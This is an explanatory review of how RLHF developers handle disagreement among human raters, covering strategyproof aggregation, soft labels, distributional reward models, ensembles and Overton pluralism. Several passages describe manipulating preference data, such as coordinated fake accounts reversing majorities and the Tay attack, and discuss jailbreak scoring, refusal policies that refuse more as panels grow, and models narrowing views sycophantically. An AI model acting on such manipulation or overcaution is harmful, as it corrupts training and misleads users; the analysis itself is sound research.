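Random dictatorship picks a rater at random for each question and gives the answer that rater reports preferring. A rater can't gain by lying, because her report matters only when the rule picks her, and then she gets the answer she reported. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in their framework, one trained model can match this procedure's average results as closely as a developer wants, so the developer doesn't need to build a separate model for each rater.

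They also prove that the loss of average value can be arbitrarily large. In the worst cases, a small group has a lot at stake and the majority weakly prefers the opposite. In the Pell Grant example, random dictatorship would mention the grant in 20% of answers, for an average value of 1.84 out of a possible 9.2. Poorer students would still do far better than under the median rule or standard training.

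Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated how large the loss might be in practice from people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. Random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction of the best average value in all four datasets, and it lost less where majorities were larger.

In the data on chatbot responses, which came from 2,387 raters, some people were worse off than if the model had chosen at random. The same was true under standard RLHF and under the policy with the highest average value. These results estimate what is lost by using a strategyproof rule, but they can't show how people would behave if they could gain by lying.

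Like random dictatorship, a majority vote on each question is strategyproof in their framework, because they assume that the value of one answer doesn't depend on the model's other answers. That assumption might fail for a rater who wants the model to be consistent, since her preferred answer to one question could depend on the model's answer to another.

### Limiting what raters know

A developer could also make manipulation harder by withholding information. To carry out the lie about B and C, a rater needs to know roughly how the others will vote, which responses are competing, and how the developer will combine the labels. If she sees only a few randomly chosen pairs, she can't tell whether a vote for C will help A or elect C.

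Secrecy does little to prevent exaggeration. A rater who wants more influence can pick her preferred response every time without knowing anything about the other raters. Secrecy also conflicts with the earlier case for letting outsiders inspect how a developer combines labels. Publishing the rule and the individual labels after training would reduce that conflict, but raters in the next round could learn from them.

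A developer can explain a strategyproof rule to everyone in advance. Under random dictatorship, for example, raters have no reason to lie even if they know each rater's exact chance of being picked.

### Who would actually do it?

Paid raters could manipulate a model because there are often few of them. InstructGPT used about 40 contractors, so each supplied about 2.5% of the work on average. A rater could have much more influence on a narrow subject, since most InstructGPT comparisons were labelled by only one person. Someone who labelled most of the comparisons about her country's politics could strongly affect how the model discusses that subject.

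Paid raters have less reason to misreport their preferences to sway the model, because many may never use it and they can lose their jobs if their answers look odd. They have a much stronger reason to give the answers they think a client wants, as did the workers Munir and colleagues described. This kind of misreporting removes disagreement from the data.

Public feedback buttons attract people with stronger motives to misreport, such as political activists or companies that want a chatbot to recommend their products. These users can also open several accounts. If 100 genuine users split 60 to 40, someone with 21 fake accounts can reverse the majority.

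*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a check for unvetted users. The developer shows each user responses from two models, one known to be better, and gives more weight to users who tend to prefer the better model's responses. This should catch people who click at random. But a manipulator can pass by answering honestly on every subject except the one she wants to influence, and an honest user with unusual tastes may fail.

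Organised campaigns are the most serious threat, because the usual definition of strategyproof covers only one person lying alone. Suppose ten coordinated accounts want response Y, and most of the other 90 raters want X:

| Method | What the ten accounts can do |
|---|---|
| VCG charges | Each claims that Y is worth $100, against $1 for each of the others. Y wins and none of the ten pays, because Y would have won without any one of them. |
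| Majority vote or median | They can win only if the other 90 split 49 to 41 or closer. |
| Random dictatorship | They decide 10% of the answers. |
| Maximin | If the method gives them their own group, and the other 90 all want only X, they can get Y half of the time. |

Random dictatorship is the most predictable of the four, because a campaign's influence is proportional to its share of accounts. VCG charges are the most vulnerable, because the ten accounts can get Y every time without paying. Maximin is also vulnerable, because it ignores the size of a group. A developer who uses maximin to protect minorities therefore needs a way to verify that a small group consists of real people with a real grievance.

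There is much more theory about manipulation than evidence of it. Park and colleagues and Kleine Buening and colleagues rely on constructed examples, and Wojtowicz and colleagues used choices from people with no particular reason to lie. Park and colleagues point to online rating systems, where users may give extreme scores to pull the average towards their own view. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of release, after what the company called a coordinated attack led Tay to post abuse. The attackers worked through the messages they sent to Tay, so the case shows that people will organise to corrupt a chatbot, but not that preference labels are easy to manipulate.

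Manipulation would also be hard to recognise in a preference dataset. A rater who falsely chooses C over B leaves the same label as one who sincerely prefers C, so deleting suspicious labels would remove honest dissent too. Researchers could measure manipulation more directly with an experiment. They could tell one group of raters that their labels will shape a model they will later use, tell another that nobody will train on their labels, and compare how the two groups judge the same responses.

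## How can a model be trained without discarding minority labels?

Several training methods use dissenting labels instead of deleting them or replacing them with the majority label. The simplest methods record only how many raters dissented, while others learn each rater's typical views or fit several complete sets of preferences.

### Training on the size of the split

A soft label records the share of raters who chose each answer. If three out of five raters find a post offensive, its soft label is 60% offensive and 40% not offensive. A classifier trained on such labels learns to predict the split for new posts, so a developer can block any post that it predicts at least 30% of raters would object to. Xu and Jurgens describe a method by Fornaciari and colleagues in which a classifier learns both a single label for each item and the split among raters, which makes it less confident about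 ambiguous items.

Soft labels don't record who dissented, so a post that offends a religious minority and a post with confusing wording can have the same 60/40 label. Soft labels also help little when a reward model gives each response a single score, because reinforcement learning can still amplify the majority's preference.

Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so they contain no splits to learn from. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, used a language model to estimate them. They had Llama-3 70B judge each pair ten times and turned the votes into a margin, m:

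m = |votes for A − 5| / 5

loss = −log σ(r_winner − r_loser − m)

The margin is 0 for a five-to-five split and 1 for a unanimous vote, and the winner is the response preferred in the original label. If the winner scores 1 point higher, the loss is 0.69 for a unanimous pair and 0.31 for an evenly split one. Training therefore widens the score gap faster when raters agree.

This method keeps less of the disagreement than a soft label does. When the ten votes are evenly divided, the margin is 0 and the ordinary loss is unchanged, so the original choice still counts as a full win. The margin also doesn't depend on which response the votes favoured. If all ten contradict the original label, the margin is 1 and training pushes the model hardest towards the response they rejected.

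Padmakumar and colleagues tested the method on 150 pairs, for which three people had estimated how ten others would vote. On the 106 prompts with several acceptable answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On the other 44, it stayed at 0.80. The gain is small for a test of this size, and the estimates are only guesses. Ten answers from one language model reflect that model's uncertainty, which may differ from how much people disagree. Padmakumar and colleagues warn that synthetic votes could misrepresent users, and recommend the method only when collecting new labels costs too much.

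### Predicting each rater's label

A model can also learn each rater's judgements separately. Xu and Jurgens describe a design by Davani and colleagues (2022) in which one shared network processes the text and a separate output for each rater predicts that person's label. In the earlier example of the reclaimed slur, the fifth rater's output could predict "harmless" for those posts while the other four predicted "offensive". The developer could then combine the five predictions by majority vote or any other rule, and change the rule later without retraining.

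A model with a separate output for each rater needs many labels from every rater, and it has no output for a new one. Embedding models reduce the problem by representing each rater as a short list of learned numbers. Raters who label alike get similar numbers, so one person's labels help to predict another's. Xu and Jurgens find that methods that share information this way, without treating all raters as identical, tend to work best. But when a model has only a few of a dissenter's labels, sharing may lead it to predict that she agrees with everyone else.

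Jury learning, a method from Gordon and colleagues, lets a developer choose whose predicted labels count. It predicts those labels from information about the text, the individual rater and the rater's demographic group. A developer might specify a jury of 12 with six members from the group that a comment insults. That group would then have half the votes even if it supplied only 5% of the dataset's raters.

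The jury's verdict depends on the quality of the predictions for those few raters. Xu and Jurgens warn that predictions for groups with little data may reflect stereotypes. They also cite evidence that models trained with demographic information rely more on individual raters' habits than on patterns shared by a group. Six simulated jurors may therefore represent the few people in the dataset much better than the community those people belong to.

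### Giving each response a spread of scores

Predicting labels is enough for a moderation filter, but RLHF also needs scores for new responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, in which a reward model predicts a spread of scores for each response. In the mean-and-variance version, the scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s. When a rater prefers A to B, the loss is

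−log Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below x. Suppose A's mean is 1 point higher than B's. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that 92% of raters prefer A. If A's is 2, the prediction falls to 69%.

The method doesn't need several labels per pair or any rater identities, because it can infer the spread from how often a response is preferred to various others. In the earlier simulation, where only half of the population valued the divisive options, a divisive option beat both good and bad ordinary options about half of the time. No single score fits that pattern, since an option scored low enough to tie with a bad option would lose to a good one. A wide spread fits much better, and the method gave the divisive options wide spreads.

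The loss treats the two responses' scores as independent, which is wrong when the responses are nearly identical. If half of raters love a joke and half hate it, nearly all of them will still prefer the version without a typo, but two wide, independent spreads of scores would predict a nearly even split. A bell curve also can't represent a response that people either love or hate, though the categorical version of the method can, because it predicts a separate probability for each of several fixed scores.

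Siththaranjan and colleagues use the predicted spreads to measure hidden context across a whole dataset:

r² = variance of μ / (variance of μ + average of s²)

If the mean scores have a variance of 3 and the average s² is 1, r² is 0.75. This means the responses account for 75% of the variation in scores, and hidden context accounts for the other 25%.

They tested the measure on Anthropic's preference data, in which raters had judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Combining the two sets without saying which was which introduced a known hidden context:

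| Training data | r², mean-and-variance version | r², categorical version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the change, but they gave different estimates of the amount of hidden context. One version gave an r² of 0.53 for the combined data, while the other gave the same value for the harmlessness data alone. A developer can therefore use one version to compare datasets but shouldn't treat a single r² as the true share of hidden context. The test also involved a difference between two questions, which is probably easier to detect than a moral difference between raters answering the same question.

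The spread can also change what training rewards. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each response by the bottom 1% of its spread, which penalises any response that some raters might strongly dislike. They tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. The categorical model scored the harmful response higher 13% of the time, compared with 25% for a standard reward model. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. Without the cautious scoring rule, the categorical model scored the harmful response higher 32% of the time, so predicting a spread did not make it safer by itself.

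### Can a reward model tell which responses divide people?

Zhang and colleagues compared their Bradley–Terry models with models that predict a spread of scores, testing how well each identified pairs with significantly diverging preferences. The Bradley–Terry models did slightly worse than guessing. The comparison used AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen undivided one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

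They also changed the mean-and-variance method to learn from all the raters' labels for each pair, including ties and whether a preference was slight or significant. Their version also accounts for raters judging similar responses alike. For HelpSteer2, they trained another model to predict how many raters would give a response each score from 1 to 5.

| Reward model | Detection, MultiPref | Detection, HelpSteer2 | Accuracy, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 |
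|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, merged labels | 0.46 | 0.48 | 66% | 68% |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 0.44 | 0.49 | 65% | 68% |
| Mean and variance, original loss | 0.55 | 0.57 | 53% | 57% |
| Mean and variance, Zhang and colleagues | 0.62 | 0.58 | 66% | 68% |
| Scores from 1 to 5 | not tested | 0.65 | not tested | 66% |

The revised mean-and-variance model detected disagreement better than the Bradley–Terry models and was just as accurate, meaning it gave the higher score to the response a rater chose just as often. The model trained with the original loss was much less accurate, although Siththaranjan and colleagues had found such a model as accurate as a standard reward model on Anthropic's data.

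Even the best detection result is weak. Suppose 15% of pairs are divided, and the models' divisiveness scores for divided and undivided pairs follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.65, flagging the 15% of pairs with the highest scores would catch only about 27% of the divided ones, and nearly three-quarters of the flagged pairs would be false alarms. A developer could use these scores to choose which pairs to send to more raters, but shouldn't rely on them to decide whether people disagree about a particular answer.

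### Several reward models at once

A wide spread shows that raters disagree about a response, but it doesn't show which other responses the dissenters would prefer. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, by Halpern, Micha and colleagues, replaces the single reward model with a weighted set of reward models, called an ensemble. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the share of the weight on models that score A above B matches the share of raters who prefer A.

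In the earlier Borda example with five raters, a single Bradley–Terry model got every pairwise share wrong. An ensemble can reproduce every share exactly and keep the minority's whole ranking by giving 60% of its weight to a model with the majority's ranking (A, B, C) and 40% to one with the minority's (B, C, A).

Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, but that a small ensemble can come close. If a developer knew the preferences of 25 randomly chosen raters and gave them equal weight, the expected squared error would be at most 0.01, or roughly ten percentage points on a typical pair. Since a developer doesn't know anyone's full preferences, the training procedure builds the ensemble in stages:

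1. Train one reward model on the soft labels.
2. Find where the ensemble's votes differ from the raters' shares.
3. Train another reward model to correct those differences, and add it.
4. Adjust all the weights, then repeat from step 2.

One study tested ensembles of up to eight reward models on four datasets, one of which used scores from models instead of people. Ensembles of two to four models came closer to the share of raters who preferred each response than any single model that always votes for one response could.

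That is a low standard on some of the datasets. Two equally weighted reward models that always disagreed would predict a 50/50 split for every pair without representing anyone, yet their average squared error would be lower than the best single model's whenever the average majority was below 75%. It was 63% in MultiPref and 74% in HelpSteer2. The result on a dataset of Reddit summaries is better evidence because the average majority there was 84%, so two such models would have had a higher error than the best single model.

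The method needs no rater identities, but the models in an ensemble may not match any real group, since different populations can produce the same pairwise shares. Halpern and colleagues also show that a developer can remove models that disagree unusually often with the population and lose little calibration. Like a minimum group size, this could exclude a small minority along with extreme views.

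### Does keeping disagreement improve the trained model?

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of handling disagreement among real raters. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five responses to prompts about gender on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. About three people rated each response, and their scores differed in 85% of cases.

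Using the toxicity ratings, the researchers trained seven language models with DPO for each way of handling disagreement. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of their outputs:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest point | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| First rater only | −0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | −0.039 |

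Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that including more perspectives makes models safer.

The results support a narrower conclusion, because averaging did about as well as keeping every rating even though it also leaves only one label per response. Majority voting may have done worse because it discards too much of a five-point scale. If three raters score a response 3, 3 and 5, the majority label is 3 but the rounded average is 4. Reducing the scale also weakened the effect, to −0.225 with three points and −0.198 with two. Unanimous ratings may have done poorly simply for lack of data, since raters agreed on only about 15% of responses.

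Lower toxicity also doesn't show that the models served minorities better. GPT-4o-mini scored every output by one standard, and the study didn't collect the dissenting raters' opinions of the trained models.

Ali and colleagues also trained models on ratings from particular groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. All three differences are smaller than the 0.084 gap between keeping every rating and majority voting. The differences don't show that one group judged better, because GPT-4o-mini's scoring of emotional awareness may just be closer to that of White and liberal raters.

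The groups' own ratings also differ less than the reported percentage suggests. Ali and colleagues write that men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did, but the extended version of the paper (2025) shows that this figure comes from an odds ratio of 0.82. If 50% of women agreed that a response was toxic, about 45% of men would.

The study covered one subject and two rich Western countries, with few conservative or older participants. Two experts checked GPT-4o-mini's scoring of 50 responses and agreed with it 85% of the time.

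### Scoring a model without a single correct label

Accuracy against a majority label doesn't measure whether a model has learned how much raters disagree. If 60% of raters find a post offensive, predictions of 51% and 99% both count as correct.

Researchers have developed other measures through the Learning With Disagreements shared tasks, competitions in which teams test their systems on the same data. The first was in 2021. The second focused on subjective tasks such as detecting misogyny and hate speech, and evaluated systems both by comparing their output with the raters' split and by a traditional score based on single labels. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes the third edition, which dropped single-label scores and set two tasks.

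In the soft-label task, systems predict the split among raters. One measure is the Manhattan distance, which adds up the errors for each possible label. If the true split is 60/40 and a system predicts 90/10, the distance is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. A prediction of 30/70 gets the same score.

Earlier editions used cross-entropy, which gives those two predictions different penalties, 0.98 and 0.87. It also gives a perfect prediction of this split a penalty of 0.67 instead of zero. Xu and Jurgens cite work by Rizzi and colleagues, which found that such properties can hide real differences between systems.

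In the perspectivist task, systems predict each rater's label. A system can predict the split exactly and still get most of the individual labels wrong. If raters 1, 2 and 3 out of five find a post offensive and the system predicts that raters 3, 4 and 5 do, its soft label is perfect but it is right about only one rater.

*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition entry in which a language model sees examples of a rater's labels and predicts that rater's other labels. Combining the individual predictions also gave competitive estimates of how the raters split overall. A developer may therefore be able to model individual raters without losing much accuracy on the overall split.

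All these scores depend on how many people labelled each test item. If a population splits 60/40 and four raters judge an item, even a perfect prediction of that split has an average squared error of 0.06. With 20 raters, the error falls to 0.012. A small difference between two systems means little if only three or four people labelled each item.

### Raters, data and privacy

The methods need different kinds of data:

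| Method | Several raters per item? | Rater identities? |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | Yes | No |
| Margins scaled to disagreement | Yes, or synthetic votes | No |
| Separate output for each rater | Not for every item, but many labels per rater | Yes |
| Jury learning | Not for every item, but many labels per rater or group | Yes, with demographic details |
| Distributional reward model | Not with the original loss, but yes for the version by Zhang and colleagues | No |
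| Pairwise-calibrated ensemble | Yes | No |

Ali and colleagues paid participants about $6,000 for 5,475 sets of ratings, or roughly $1.10 per set. At that price, one rater for each of 10,000 responses would cost about $11,000, and 15 raters for each about $165,000. A developer could instead use 15 raters for 1,000 responses and one for the rest, at a cost of about $26,000. The developer could use those 1,000 responses to test how well a model predicts disagreement, but the model would have fewer examples of disagreement to learn from than if every response had 15 raters.

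Spreading the rating across many people gives a better sample of opinion but leaves little data on each person. Ali and colleagues collected only five sets of ratings per participant, far too few to train a separate output for each. In one part of DICES, 123 people each judged 350 conversations. This suits per-rater models much better but represents fewer people. Ensembles avoid this problem, but they take more computing, because each reward model needs its own training run and may then need its own language model.

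Per-rater models also create a privacy risk. A model that predicts how someone would judge posts about religion, sex or politics is in effect a profile of that person's beliefs, and jury learning adds demographic details. Replacing names with codes offers limited protection if an employer can match a code to a payroll record. Raters who fear being identified may give safer answers, and the dataset would then lose some of the minority views the developer wanted to keep.

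## What should a model say when raters disagree?

Even a model that predicted exactly how raters would split would still have to choose a reply. Take the user who asks whether to tell her dying father that the family business has failed, and suppose 60% of raters favour telling him. A developer could train the model to do any of the following:

- Give the majority's answer and advise her to tell him.
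- Ask a question first, such as whether her father has asked about the business.
- Give an Overton response, which sets out the range of reasonable views in one answer.
- Adapt to the user, for example by stressing honesty if she has said that she values it most.
- Vary its answers in proportion to opinion, so that 60% of people who ask this question hear that they should tell him.
- Follow the most cautious rater, and decline to advise her if anyone thinks that advice could do harm.

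Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguished three kinds of pluralism that match items on this list. A model has Overton pluralism if its output contains every reasonable answer to a question. In politics, the Overton window is the range of positions the public finds acceptable. A model has steerable pluralism if people can direct it to reflect a particular perspective. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation for a single user as one form of this. A model has distributional pluralism if, over many answers, it gives each view about as often as a chosen population holds it.

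These definitions can require different replies. Suppose 60% of people would tell the father, 35% would spare him the news, and 5% would tell him in order to hurt him. An Overton response would include the first two views and leave out the cruel one, whatever the percentages, so someone has to judge which views are reasonable. A distributional model needs only a survey of people's views, and it would give the cruel advice to one user in 20.

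### Matching the reply to the cause

The best reply depends on why raters disagree:

| Why raters disagree | Example | Reply that fits |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt is unclear | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" | A question, or an answer to each reading |
| Taste | How long an explanation should be | Whatever this user prefers, with the majority's preference as a default |
| Factual error | Whether antibiotics cure colds | The correct answer |
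| Moral dispute | What to tell the dying father | An Overton response |
| Dispute about risk | Whether to explain wound care to someone who self-harms | A rule that people have agreed in advance |
| No real opinion | Which reply to "Hello" is better | Any of them |

For the database prompt from HelpSteer2, one response described the features of PostgreSQL, a database program, and the other imitated its command line. Only the user knows which they wanted, so asking makes sense if a wrong guess would waste much work. If both answers are short, giving both is quicker.

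A clarifying question may help with a moral dispute, but it can't settle it. If the answer reveals that the father has asked his daughter directly about the business, sparing him would mean lying to him, and some raters would change their minds. When the disagreement comes from a factual error, neither a question nor a list of views helps. Someone who asks whether antibiotics work on colds needs to hear that they don't, even if 40% of raters think they do.

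A model that gives each opinion as often as people hold it is useful to a researcher who wants to try out a survey before paying real participants. It rarely suits a person who wants advice, because chance would decide which answer she got.

Zhang and colleagues mention a policy of refusing if anyone thinks that complying is unsafe. The effect of this policy depends on how many people the developer asks. If 5% of a population objects to a request, at least one rater will object 23% of the time in a panel of five, 64% of the time in a panel of 20, and over 99% of the time in a panel of 100. A developer who hired more raters to understand disagreement better would get a model that refused far more often. Refusing when at least a fixed share of raters objects avoids this problem, and the share can be low for requests where a bad answer could kill someone.

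### Using predicted disagreement as a trigger

A developer could also have the system decide, prompt by prompt, when to depart from an ordinary answer:

1. The model drafts one or more responses.
2. A reward model that predicts a spread of scores, as described in the previous section, estimates how much raters would disagree about each draft.
3. The system compares the estimate with a threshold that the developer has set.
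4. Above the threshold, the model asks a question, gives an Overton response or follows a more cautious rule.

Zhang and colleagues built something close to the first half of this system to find divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real requests to chatbots. For each prompt, they took responses from five leading models and estimated how likely raters were to give each response either the lowest or the highest score. They then read the 50 prompts with the highest average estimates. In 21 of them, the dispute was about whether to comply or refuse, and eight were unclear. At least 21 fitted neither description, so the system can't choose a reply from a high estimate alone.

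They used the reward model from the previous section that had an AUROC of 0.65. If a trigger detected contested prompts equally well, and 300 of every 1,000 prompts were contested, the same bell-curve assumption would give the developer choices like these:

| Threshold | Contested prompts caught, out of 300 | False alarms, out of 700 | Share of changed replies that fall on contested prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
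| High | 41 | 35 | 54% |
| Medium | 152 | 210 | 42% |
| Low | 270 | 538 | 33% |

At the medium threshold, the model would miss about half of the contested prompts, and most of its hedged replies would answer prompts that raters largely agreed about. A prompt picked at random would be contested 30% of the time, so the detector improves fairly little on chance.

A better detector would improve these numbers but leave two problems. Many disputes are only about length or format, where an Overton response wouldn't help the user. The detector also couldn't distinguish a dispute between reasonable people from one in which a fifth of raters are prejudiced or misinformed. It would be safer to have people read the prompts it flags and write a rule for each kind of request.

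### How AI judges mark these replies

Developers often use one language model to judge the output of another, in benchmarks and in training. If the judge marks down clarifying questions, models will learn to stop asking them, even if users find them helpful.

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues compared an AI judge's verdicts on pairs where raters' preferences diverged with its verdicts on pairs where raters agreed. In the MultiPref dataset, the judge picked a winner in 74% of the divided pairs and 73% of the others. A judge that recognised disagreement would have called more of the divided pairs ties. In HelpSteer2, the judge did so to some extent, picking a winner in 57% of the divided pairs and 65% of the others.

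When raters were divided between a response that complied and one that refused, the judge chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. When both responses refused, one that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of the time, and one that simply said the model couldn't comply lost 71% of the time. Refusals that criticised the user's request or values won 65% of the time, a preference that is harder to defend.

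For unclear prompts, the researchers compared clarifying questions with Overton responses, meaning here answers to several readings of the prompt. The judge gave the Overton responses an average of 8.48 out of 10 and the questions 6.94. Among the WildBench prompts the researchers read by hand, the benchmark's own judge preferred the complying response in all 21 cases where one model complied and the other refused. In six of the unclear cases, a model asked for clarification, and the judge preferred the other model's response in five of them.

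Zhang and colleagues call the gap between 8.48 and 6.94 a bias because they regard the two ways of handling an unclear prompt as equally valid. But the gap may not be a bias, because an answer that covers both readings may serve people better than a clarifying question. Asking the people who wrote the prompts would show whether it does. The scores also don't show how a judge would treat an Overton response to a moral question. The results on divided pairs are stronger evidence of a problem, because the human raters had not agreed on a verdict for the judge to match. All these results are for judges from 2024, which developers have replaced several times since.

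### How much of the Overton window do models cover?

Models already give something like Overton responses. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2025) compared language models before and after developers trained them to be helpful. The trained models' answers varied less between attempts, but they were longer, and a single answer often combined information that the original model had spread over several.

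In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked people how well models' replies represented their views. They recruited 1,208 participants to reflect the US population and used 60 questions. Fifteen were on political subjects such as gun control, and 45 were on values and everyday life, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age. Participants wrote their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well each of eight models' replies represented it, and voted on statements by other participants. The researchers grouped people who had voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. A reply counted as covering a viewpoint if that group's average rating of it was at least 4.

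A model's score is the share of viewpoints it covered, averaged over the questions, so a score of 1 would mean it covered every viewpoint. All eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41, and even their combined replies reached only 0.69. On gun control, seven of the eight covered none of the six viewpoints.

A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by how many people hold it, and its results can differ greatly from the first version's. On a question about Russia as an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick each covered four of the eight viewpoints, but only 7% of the participants held the four that Claude covered, while 86% held the four that Llama covered.

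A score of 1 is probably the wrong target. Participants disapproved of 38% of the statements from outside their own group, so a reply that fairly includes everyone will contain much that each reader rejects, and some readers may rate it lower for that. Some viewpoints are also held by very few people. On gay conversion therapy, three models covered only two of 13 viewpoints, but 82% of participants held one of those two. Each further viewpoint that the other models covered added about 1.6 percentage points, equivalent to one person out of 61. The unweighted score rewards a model as much for representing that one person as for representing a large group.

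The researchers also compared their results with an earlier study of political slant. Among the seven models in both studies, those with higher Overton scores tended to seem more slanted to readers (correlation 0.41). This finding is plausible, because a bland answer can seem neutral by leaving out every view that might annoy someone, but seven models are too few to establish it.

Because surveys of this size are expensive, Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict the participants' ratings. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the automated and human results. But the predictions can be far off for a particular model. On the political questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first of the eight models by Gemini's predictions but seventh by the participants' ratings. The same method gave three models from 2025 scores of 0.35 (Grok-4), 0.33 (GPT-5.1) and 0.19 (Gemini 3 Pro),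 so newer models had not clearly improved on older ones.

Other tests use different evidence of what the reasonable views are. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) split people's answers in natural discussions into separate claims and checked how many of them a model's reply included. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trained a model to give Overton responses, and the model covered more views than models that were only instructed to do so. The scores come from software that checks whether a reply implies certain statements. Poole-Dayan and colleagues criticise earlier tests of this kind for relying on a fixed list of values instead of asking people whether they feel represented.

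Every such benchmark measures the range of views that a particular group considers reasonable. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends recording who judged each view to be reasonable, since a model could score well on an American benchmark while omitting what most people in Malaysia or Morocco think.

Mundada and colleagues also found that models covered fewer views once the user had revealed a belief. Someone who says she has always believed in honesty may hear mainly the case for telling her father. This removes the views she is least likely to have considered, even though it looks like helpful adaptation. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that a pluralistic model should say when a view is one of several reasonable ones, point out where the user's view conflicts with others, and change its position only for reasons, such as new evidence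 or a value that the user had not considered. The user repeating herself or getting annoyed would not count as a reason.

### What developers' rules require

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI released a new edition of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the new edition dropped most of its detailed guidance on style, because the right style depends on the user. It kept a firmer rule that models should treat questions objectively. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one based on what they might like to hear. When it helps someone compare job offers, it can use priorities she has mentioned before, such as predictable hours, provided it tells her so and lets her correct them.

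Separating taste from opinion is sensible. A model that misjudges how long an answer should be wastes some of the user's time, but she can see the mistake at once. If it guesses her politics and answers accordingly, she may never learn that it left anything out.

The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that when a request is ambiguous, the model should cover all the possibilities where it can and ask for clarification as needed. Zhang and colleagues found the same order of preference in their AI judge.

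The emphasis on objectivity is older. The February 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* called for "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources without imposing an editorial stance", as TechRadar's *ChatGPT is going to be less constrained on sensitive topics* reported. That edition also gave an unequivocal yes as a good answer to "Do Black lives matter?", so OpenAI did not want the model to survey views on every politically divisive question. The October 2025 edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), explained that the company writes such defaults down because a model's behaviour would be harder to predict if it tried to work out from general principles how to combine political neutrality with helping a user explore ideas.

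OpenAI also recruited about 1,000 members of the public in 19 countries to review how models should behave in areas where values differ. Where their preferences differed from the Model Spec, the company made some changes but did not adopt others, citing practical difficulties. In Coyne's terms, OpenAI treated the participants' preferences as evidence and kept the authority to decide.

Anthropic's equivalent of OpenAI's Model Spec is a written constitution for its Claude models. Thezvi contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's rules of action. Rules make it easier for outsiders to check whether a model has treated a contested question as promised, but good judgement may cope better with questions that no rule anticipated. Both kinds of standard describe aims that models may not meet. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*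 reports OpenAI's statement that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec.

### False balance

Setting out several views side by side can make them look equally well supported. For example, a reply would mislead its reader if it gave one paragraph to doctors who say that antibiotics don't cure colds and another to people who think they do, even if it described both views accurately.

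Supporters of Overton responses can answer that the definition includes only reasonable views, and that a reply can include how strong the evidence for each one is. This works for antibiotics but less well for questions that mix facts and values, such as whether a country should bring back the death penalty. Someone may be factually mistaken about whether executions deter murder, but not about whether murderers deserve to die. A good reply would give the evidence on deterrence once and present a range of views only on what murderers deserve.

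Current scores do little to discourage false balance because they mostly count whether a view appears. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) measured mention and emphasis separately, using clinical decisions on which physicians had also given their views. With each value weighted by the physicians' choices, models averaged 0.85 for mentioning relevant values but 0.62 for emphasis. A model can name nearly every consideration and still give some much less attention than others. Benchmarks of moral questions would be more informative if they reported both scores.

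### Evasiveness

Someone who asks a model for advice about lying to a dying person probably already knows that people disagree about it, so she may find a list of other people's opinions evasive.

An Overton response can be more helpful than that. It can connect each view to her situation by explaining that telling her father gives him a chance to say what he wants done, while sparing him makes sense if he can no longer do anything about it. It can also offer a tentative opinion, as long as it says that reasonable people would disagree. The objection is to a model that withholds every judgement, and OpenAI's rule against an editorial stance comes closer to requiring that than Sorensen and colleagues' definition does.

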